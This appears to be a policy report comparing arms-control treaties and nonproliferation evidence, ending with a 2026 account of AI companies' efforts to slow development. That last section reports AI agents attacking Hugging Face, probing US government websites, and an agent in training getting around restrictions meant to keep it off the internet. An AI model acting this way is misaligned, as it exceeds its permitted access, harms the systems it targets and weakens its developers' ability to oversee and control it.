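In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments agreed on a convention that committed them to research but not to cuts. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that year. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments banned these and many other chemicals.

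A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont fought regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell replacements. Many uses still had no good substitute when governments signed the treaty, but the prospect of a ban made substitutes worth developing.

Members could not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and it lost more of them as more countries joined. Barrett and Dannenberg suggested similar restrictions to make cooperation worthwhile when nobody knows where the danger begins. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund. With these incentives, every member of the United Nations joined.

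Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much they make and trade of the chemicals that destroy ozone, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers announced that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, when they should have been falling. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The treaty has ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by the 2060s over Antarctica.

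### How countries leave

Finke surveys how treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of these treaties has a clause that would end the whole treaty once a condition is met, such as the danger having disappeared. Their clauses on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave while the danger remains.

Under the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, a member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member itself judges whether this has happened, but it must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council. Three months is short compared with most of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites, about seven in ten of which required at least four. The Washington naval treaty required two years' notice, and the Montreal Protocol requires one. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons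 also requires a year, and a member at war stays bound until the war is over.

Countries rarely withdraw from these treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended its withdrawal just before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, though many governments don't accept that it did so legally. It tested a bomb three years later. A country can thus build reactors and train engineers as a member in good standing and then leave. A ban on withdrawal might not stop a government that has decided to build a bomb, since it could stay in the treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. A ban might also discourage some countries from joining. A longer notice period would at least give other members more time to respond, if the departing country observed it.

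### What the successes have in common

Most of the entries in this table are judgements, and "substitute" means anything that makes it easier to do without the banned thing.

| | Military value | Possible producers | Visibility | Substitute | Great powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | One, soon several | Large plants | None | Divided | Never adopted |
| NPT | Very high | Dozens of countries | Large plants | Protection by an ally | Superpowers in favour | About 190 members, six found in breach, nine nuclear states |
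| Biological Weapons Convention | Seemed low | Almost any country | Very low | Nuclear weapons, for some | In favour, but one cheated | 189 members, one vast violation admitted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Moderate | Most industrial countries | Moderate | Other weapons | In favour | 193 members, 72,000 tonnes destroyed, use by Syria |
| Montreal Protocol | None | A few large companies | High, in the air | New chemicals | In favour | All UN members, about 99% phased out |

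Treaties have succeeded more often when the technology had little military value, but this pattern is not reliable. The United States saw little use for germ weapons, while the Soviet Union hid an enormous programme. Having few producers helped with CFCs because those producers had something else to sell, but it was not enough in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. Being able to detect violations seems to matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one. Soviet negotiators rejected the Baruch Plan for reasons other than the ease of hiding uranium plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention might have held better if germ factories were as easy to find as CFCs in the air.

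Support from the great powers looks close to necessary for a treaty to succeed. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because the technology was much the same in both years. By 1968 the Soviet Union had become a nuclear power with an interest in keeping others out. But this change can't fully explain the treaty's success, because the treaty also required much less than the plan, letting the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs.

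Comparing these five cases can't show which conditions mattered, because the conditions tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them, and nobody knows whether it would have worked without the trade measures or without the substitutes. Differences between the results of the conventions on germs and gas can't be credited to inspections alone, even though the two have similar members and purposes, because gas is also easier to detect and governments finished the chemical convention after the Cold War. Counts of known violations are misleading too, since fewer violations are discovered when a treaty has no inspectors. One secret laboratory working with germs that spread might be enough to cause a catastrophe, yet the convention on germs has the weakest checks of the five treaties. In the other four cases, a single violation, however terrible, would usually leave most of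 the world unharmed.

### Do countries ban only what they don't want?

Sceptics think treaties only record decisions that governments have already made for other reasons. Edelman argues that Cold War agreements often endorsed the weapons programmes both sides were planning anyway, and that deep cuts in weapons came once the dispute over Europe had eased. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons supports this view, since none of its 95 signatories has nuclear weapons.

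A fair test of the claim that governments give up only weapons they don't want has to look at what they were doing beforehand. If the only evidence that a government doesn't want a weapon is that it agreed to a ban, the claim can never be wrong. The Baruch Plan fits the claim well, since both superpowers wanted the bomb and neither gave it up. America's part in the Biological Weapons Convention fits too. The Soviet part fits in a more disturbing way, because a government may sign a ban on a weapon it wants if it expects to get away with cheating.

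The chemical convention fits less well. The United States had started making new chemical weapons in 1987, but then spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its stocks. It may have done so partly because old shells were leaking and nuclear weapons made chemical ones unnecessary. Assad, however, clearly wanted his chemical weapons, and still gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals because he feared air strikes. Coercion got most of the declared stock out of Syria, though not all the weapons.

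Whether many governments wanted nuclear weapons depended on what their neighbours did, and the superpowers used the NPT to ban others from acquiring weapons they intended to keep themselves. CFCs are the clearest exception to the sceptics' rule. Companies and consumers wanted them, governments agreed to cut them before replacements were ready for many uses, and the Montreal Protocol made people want them less. The closest replacement for nuclear weapons is an ally's promise of protection, which is no use to a great power with no stronger ally.

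## Statistics on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

Five treaties are too few for statistical analysis, but dozens of countries have had to decide whether to build nuclear weapons, and political scientists have coded those decisions year by year. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored starting a weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten (today's nine nuclear states and South Africa) acquired weapons they could deliver.

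People in the 1960s expected far more countries to get nuclear weapons than did. President Kennedy said in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. By the end of the 1970s there were at most eight.

### Why the counts don't show that prevention worked

Of the 31 countries that explored the bomb, 21 never built it, but prevention may not explain all of those cases. A country that "explored" the bomb may have done little more than ask a committee for a report, and it may have lost interest because of the cost or a change of government. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain the small number of nuclear states mostly by countries' security situations. They argue that a country wants the bomb only if it faces a grave threat and no ally reliably protects it. Its enemies may also stop it before the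 bomb is ready unless it is strong compared with them or has a powerful ally. Few countries meet both conditions. This explanation overlaps with prevention, though, because the United States promised to protect some allies partly to keep them from building bombs.

The counts can also hide successes. A government that never explored the bomb because it feared the consequences doesn't appear among the 31.

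Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline too, because it was a warning that governments acted on. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the old belief that nuclear power would spread the bomb was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because people who held it pressed for controls. As a result, a country with nuclear power stations is more likely to be caught if it works on a weapon, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

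The data are uncertain because governments hide weapons programmes. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warns that nobody knows how accurate or complete the lists of these programmes are. Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17. With so few cases, reclassifying one country can change a statistical result.

Most of the countries that never got the bomb stopped before launching a programme (14 of 21), while most of those that launched one succeeded (10 of 17). Small corrections to the counts would not change this pattern. However, several of the countries that launched programmes were great powers that nobody was in a position to stop.

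### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduce the number?

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke compared countries year by year from 1939 to 1992. They studied separately why countries start weapons programmes and why they end up with weapons. Security threats and technical ability made a programme more likely. Security threats, economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which countries ended up with weapons. Members of the NPT were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had deterred proliferation worldwide.

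Both findings could be true if the treaty mainly attracts countries that don't want nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 countries don't want them and 20 do. Nearly all of the 80 join the treaty, and so do 10 of the 20. Of the countries that want nuclear weapons, five of the 10 members and five of the 10 non-members build them.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that don't want the bomb | 76 | 4 |
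| Countries that want it | 10 | 10 |
| Countries that build it | 5 | 5 |
| Share that build it | 6% | 36% |

Suppose that ten countries that want the bomb are inside a treaty and ten are outside it, and that members are one-sixth as likely as non-members to build the bomb even though the treaty has had no effect. A researcher who knew which countries wanted the bomb could avoid wrongly crediting the treaty by comparing those two groups of ten.

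In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to estimate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They used a country's circumstances in a given year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched pairs of cases with similar estimates in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review published by the American think tank CSIS. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that members were less likely to acquire a weapon.

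The percentages presumably include years in which a country was continuing an existing programme. If each member had a 1.14 per cent chance of starting one in a given year, 150 members would start one or two programmes a year, far more than the world has seen.

Matching can only correct for differences that appear in the data, and governments that want the bomb have strong reasons to hide their intentions. CSIS describes three kinds of treaty member that look alike from outside. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered them. In a few, a new government that wants the bomb may regret the membership it inherited but fear that leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, and nobody knows how large they are.

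Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a factor missing from their analysis would need quite a strong influence to overturn their result. Minor omissions therefore probably don't matter, but the main omission is a government's desire for the bomb, which could easily have that much influence.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. A convincing test would require countries to join at random, or a comparison with a world without the treaty. The treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but the sixfold difference is better treated as a rough upper estimate than as a measurement.

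CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty before producing its own. This record is impressive, but it would look much the same if most members had never tried to build nuclear weapons.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

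Selection makes the treaty look more effective than it is, but it can make sanctions look less effective. Suppose ten governments are considering building nuclear weapons and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The two that go ahead are the ones with the least to lose, and sanctions fail to stop either. Someone who counted only the sanctions imposed would miss the eight governments that were deterred and conclude that sanctions never work.

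Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made American threats of sanctions believable, so the programmes that remained belonged mostly to isolated governments. Sanctions did not halt programmes already under way. Miller used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

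Miller's argument explains why the best-known sanctions, such as those on North Korea, have worked so poorly. Its weakness is that NPT membership was growing and suppliers were tightening controls on nuclear exports in the same decades, so some of the countries Miller counts as deterred may have held back for other reasons. Still, the finding fits Bleek's counts, in which most of the countries that gave up did so before they had a programme.

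### Bombing nuclear sites

When sanctions come too late, people usually propose force. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks delayed it less, because they often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were.

The peacetime result rests on only two strikes, as the same two researchers explain in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). Israel carried out both, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and each strike targeted a single site. The 1981 strike also had an indirect benefit, because France, Iraq's main supplier, refused to help Iraq afterwards.

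Historians still argue about whether the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and inspectors were already visiting it. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb when it lost the Gulf War ten years later.

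The strike may not have been the only cause of that programme, since Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran and might have wanted a bomb anyway. But Braut-Hegghammer's account seriously weakens the use of Osirak as proof that bombing works, because Iraq ended up closer to a weapon and outsiders knew less about its programme.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with only a few facilities may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the full process of making nuclear material can rebuild quickly and has a stronger motive after the attack. Syria, which is not known to have tried again, fits this pattern. Iraq fits less well, because it had little to rebuild after the 1981 attack but continued anyway. Braut-Hegghammer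 acknowledges that the threats a country faces also matter.

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that strikes have caused the most delay when the target was still far from having a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. At that stage, the attacker has the weakest evidence that the target wants a bomb at all.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was unlikely to happen and unlikely to work. Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, probably had some secret ones, and had enough experts of its own to rebuild. The attack they had thought unlikely came in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. The two countries began a second war on 28 February 2026, and its heaviest fighting ended in April without a settlement.

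The 2025 strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but American intelligence analysts were more cautious. Three people familiar with the analysts' estimates described them to Reuters in May 2026, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua summarised the Reuters report in *Reuters* (2026). The table compares those estimates, and what IAEA inspectors could see, before and after the strikes.

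| | Before June 2025 | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| Time Iran would need to build a bomb | 3–6 months | 9–12 months (May 2026) |
| Inspections | Almost daily | One power station, last visited in September 2026 |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | About 440 kg | Amount and location unverified |

The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need. The second war had added nothing by May, partly because it mainly targeted Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Some effects are harder to measure in months. Israel has killed leading nuclear scientists, and Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, thinks damage to Iran's air defences makes its sites harder to protect.

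Those six months are how long Iran would take to build a bomb after deciding to, and it may not have decided. They don't measure how long the strikes postponed an Iranian bomb. Before the 2025 war the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. If Iran had no plan to build a bomb, the strikes delayed nothing and may have given it a reason to want one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in November 2025 that the strikes had delayed Iran's ability to get a bomb "considerably", but that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild.

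Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is the larger worry. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, which is a short technical step away, and the stock would be enough for about ten bombs. Analysts think roughly half of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, too deep for American bombs to reach. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but in June 2026 the agency told its members that it could not give the stock's size, composition or location, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

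By 13 November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons, and it had also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the only site inspectors have visited this year is the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Its working reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so inspectors can learn little there about a possible bomb.

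Inspectors have never seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan, one of the most important sites. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that nobody has confirmed the plant's exact location or condition.

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover for the strikes. In November the State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran objected that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. This is another case of the transparency–security trade-off, which two wars have made worse. Force does not seem to have made a deal more likely either. American intelligence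 analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* observes that scholars mostly judge the NPT by whether new nuclear states appear. By that measure the strikes on Iran have not failed, since Iran is not known to have a bomb. They added perhaps six months of warning but ended almost daily inspections, and without inspectors a government may not notice when those months begin. Whether the strikes were worth the lost inspections depends on whether Iran was about to build a bomb in 2025, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

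### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Nuclear weapons are one technology, and perhaps an unusual one. In her essay for AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, Grace listed technologies that she guessed would be valuable, but that people seem to develop or adopt far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. Besides the vaccines, weapons and reproductive technologies already mentioned, she included nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and much research on human beings. She estimated that dealing with ethics rules and data protection made up more than half of the work on one of her own surveys.

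A list like this can refute the claim that people always build whatever would be profitable, because one good example, such as human cloning, is enough. It can't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace was looking for cases of restraint and the list doesn't include the failures. Ten successes would be more encouraging if people had tried to hold back twenty technologies than if they had tried with a thousand. Bleek's dataset is more useful for this because it includes the countries that got the bomb as well as those that didn't.

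It is also uncertain why each technology on the list was held back. Nuclear power was often expensive, so safety rules may have been only part of the reason. Most of the technologies were only slowed, or limited in some places. Hundreds of nuclear reactors are running, American companies frack on a huge scale, and farmers in many countries grow genetically modified crops. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list the technologies that looked both profitable and dangerous in, say, 1970, and find out what happened to all of them.

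### Stopping, delaying or limiting

The statistics on nuclear weapons best support the claim that prevention can limit how many countries build them. There are nine nuclear states, far fewer than people feared in 1963, and the studies of the treaty and of sanctions both suggest that prevention was part of the reason, though they don't show how large a part. The evidence that prevention can delay a country is thinner, coming from two peacetime strikes with disputed results and from Iran, where the delay seems to be months. Nothing in the data suggests that prevention can stop a technology altogether, since the United States built the bomb in 1945 and nine other countries followed.

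These results apply best to technologies that depend on something scarce. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium that only large, specialised plants can produce, and inspectors can measure it in kilograms. Governments can therefore track the material, suppliers can withhold it, and militaries can bomb the plants. Growing a pathogen takes only ordinary laboratory equipment and a tiny sample, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to how well anyone could control pathogens.

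Advanced AI falls somewhere in between. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But a finished model is a file that people can copy, and destroying the data centre would not destroy the copies, so threats to sabotage AI projects might not delay them for long.

The nuclear statistics also mostly describe what strong countries did to weaker ones. Sanctions deterred governments that depended on the United States, and Israel bombed neighbours that could not easily hit back. For AI, the countries that would have to hold back are the United States and China. No dataset contains a case of outsiders stopping a country that size from building a weapon it had decided it needed.

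## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

Nobody can force the United States or China to stop building advanced AI, so a slowdown has to begin with those building it. In the second half of 2026, most of the leading American AI companies said they wanted one, although they were competing fiercely and no law or treaty required it.

### From July to September

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026),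 and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The signatories of the statement wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Some journalists took the statement as a plea to slow AI down, as in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, but in the sentences quoted there the signatories ask only for "the option to buy time". OpenAI supported this as a company but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", according to its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

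Less than seven weeks later, several chief executives thought the need had arisen. NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* reports that OpenAI launched its Astra model on 3 September and admitted at the same press conference that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems, and that Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

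Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

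The heads of other AI companies endorsed different things. Altman promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about one of Amodei's two main worries, AI systems that help to build their successors, because this happens inside the companies before any public release.

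Nobody set a date for the slowdown either. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a model that the slowdown would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new flagship models that month.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. A committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

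The accord has no penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor asks for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly.

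This accord sets no limit on how fast a company may advance, so even strict auditors would not slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still help a later agreement on pace, since outsiders already working inside the companies could also check whether the companies had slowed down. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that the measures might become law.

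### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay and a memo from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both appeared on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. This goes well beyond the accord, because it would give someone other than the company the power to block a model.

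He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). That would allow at most about four to six generations a year, even if AI could eventually build a model in a day. But a company could evade the rule by making many small improvements and calling the result the same model, so the law would need to define "new model" carefully.

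OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety improved. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It also promised to publish its own progress on perplexity, though rivals could learn from what it publishes.

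A shared measure would help companies see how fast each was advancing. They would have to test their models on the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training. But an agreed threshold would not show where the danger begins. Without a penalty, the companies might also ignore it, much as the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment fell short of their own cautious targets. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

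### What the companies actually stopped

The companies stopped more of their work than critics of the September statements might have expected, though most of the stoppages followed accidents.

| Date | Company | What it stopped | How long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Unclear | Launch of Astra in September |
| August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Other training |
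| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear | Work on less capable models |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Existing products |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale work |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing its most advanced training and moving resources to safety. This was probably the July pause, since *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted the September pause as the second in three months. If so, OpenAI launched a major new model about two weeks after the August report. A pause in training does not necessarily delay the release of models a company has already trained.

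Condon linked the September pause to incidents on American government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause more specifically to an agent in training that got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and then testing the system's security further. OpenAI also said it would never resume training that particular model. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

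Anthropic's August stoppages were narrower. The company suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, and briefly suspended its own tests too. It later resumed most of the affected training with better monitoring and isolation, according to *Axios* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced pauses.

In all these cases, a company paused until it had repaired something, not until a rival paused too. Anthropic's November delay is different, because Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It is also moving more than 100 additional staff to security work. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects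 it to make up part of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is much smaller relative to Anthropic's own progress. Earlier in November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If the company made no progress for six weeks and kept to the new speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old speed.

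Anthropic made this estimate possible by letting METR's researchers study internal data and interview staff. This is encouraging for verification, because a neutral body saw enough to contradict the impression that Anthropic was slowing down, without any rival having to see the company's secrets. But Anthropic chose to give METR this access, and nothing obliges a less willing company to do the same.

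### Earlier promises to pause alone

AI companies had made earlier promises to stop. In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it no longer firmly promised to do this alone, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

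Both companies had made their restraint depend partly on other people's. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, but the condition is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to race. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would make that judgment, at a time when it would have more to lose by stopping than ever before.

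### Customers, investors and antitrust law

Commercial pressure makes a company reluctant to wait alone. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by a researcher who missed the chance to sign the July statement, raises the worry that the two leading companies have to keep racing to pay their debts and justify their valuations. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that when Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

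Investors may tolerate delays better than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, because the price had been swinging widely since the company went public on 19 November. A six-week delay also has little effect on this quarter's sales. Shareholders might react differently if customers began to leave for a rival with a better model.

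The companies could ease this pressure by promising to wait together, but American antitrust law restricts such promises. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel limiting supply, and good motives are not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies even from joint safety testing. Anthropic then raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent it.

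On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, news emerged of an antitrust suit alleging that AI companies had illegally agreed to slow down. By then the companies had publicly endorsed a common aim, but they had not announced a timetable or a model they would delay, so the suit is better evidence of the legal risk than of an actual agreement. Each company is free to slow down by itself, but it could break the law by telling a rival "we will if you will", which is the assurance that cautious rivals need. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

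The companies also differ in how much they want to slow down. NDTV lists the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as having called for slower development, but not the head of Meta, though Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Microsoft's chief attended the signing of the accord but did not sign it. This is weak evidence of opposition, since the head of Microsoft's AI division later said there was "no path forward without regulation". Musk's remark about research is more serious, because a company that keeps its research at full speed can make the others feel they must do so too, even if it releases nothing.

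### Washington and Beijing

The companies asked President Trump for help. He called the warnings of danger "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. In late September he agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and would stay there. At the signing of the accord, he predicted that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought companies could regulate themselves and feared that hasty rules would make the United States lose the race.

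Vice-President JD Vance responded to the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He was right that each company could pause its own work without anyone's permission. But that would not stop the others, so the companies were asking the government to act.

Amodei also takes the fear of China seriously. He wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He hopes his plan will gain a year or two for safety work, but says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed down alone, they could lose their whole lead before gaining as much time as he hopes for. Export controls might widen the lead, but otherwise the plan depends on China slowing down too.

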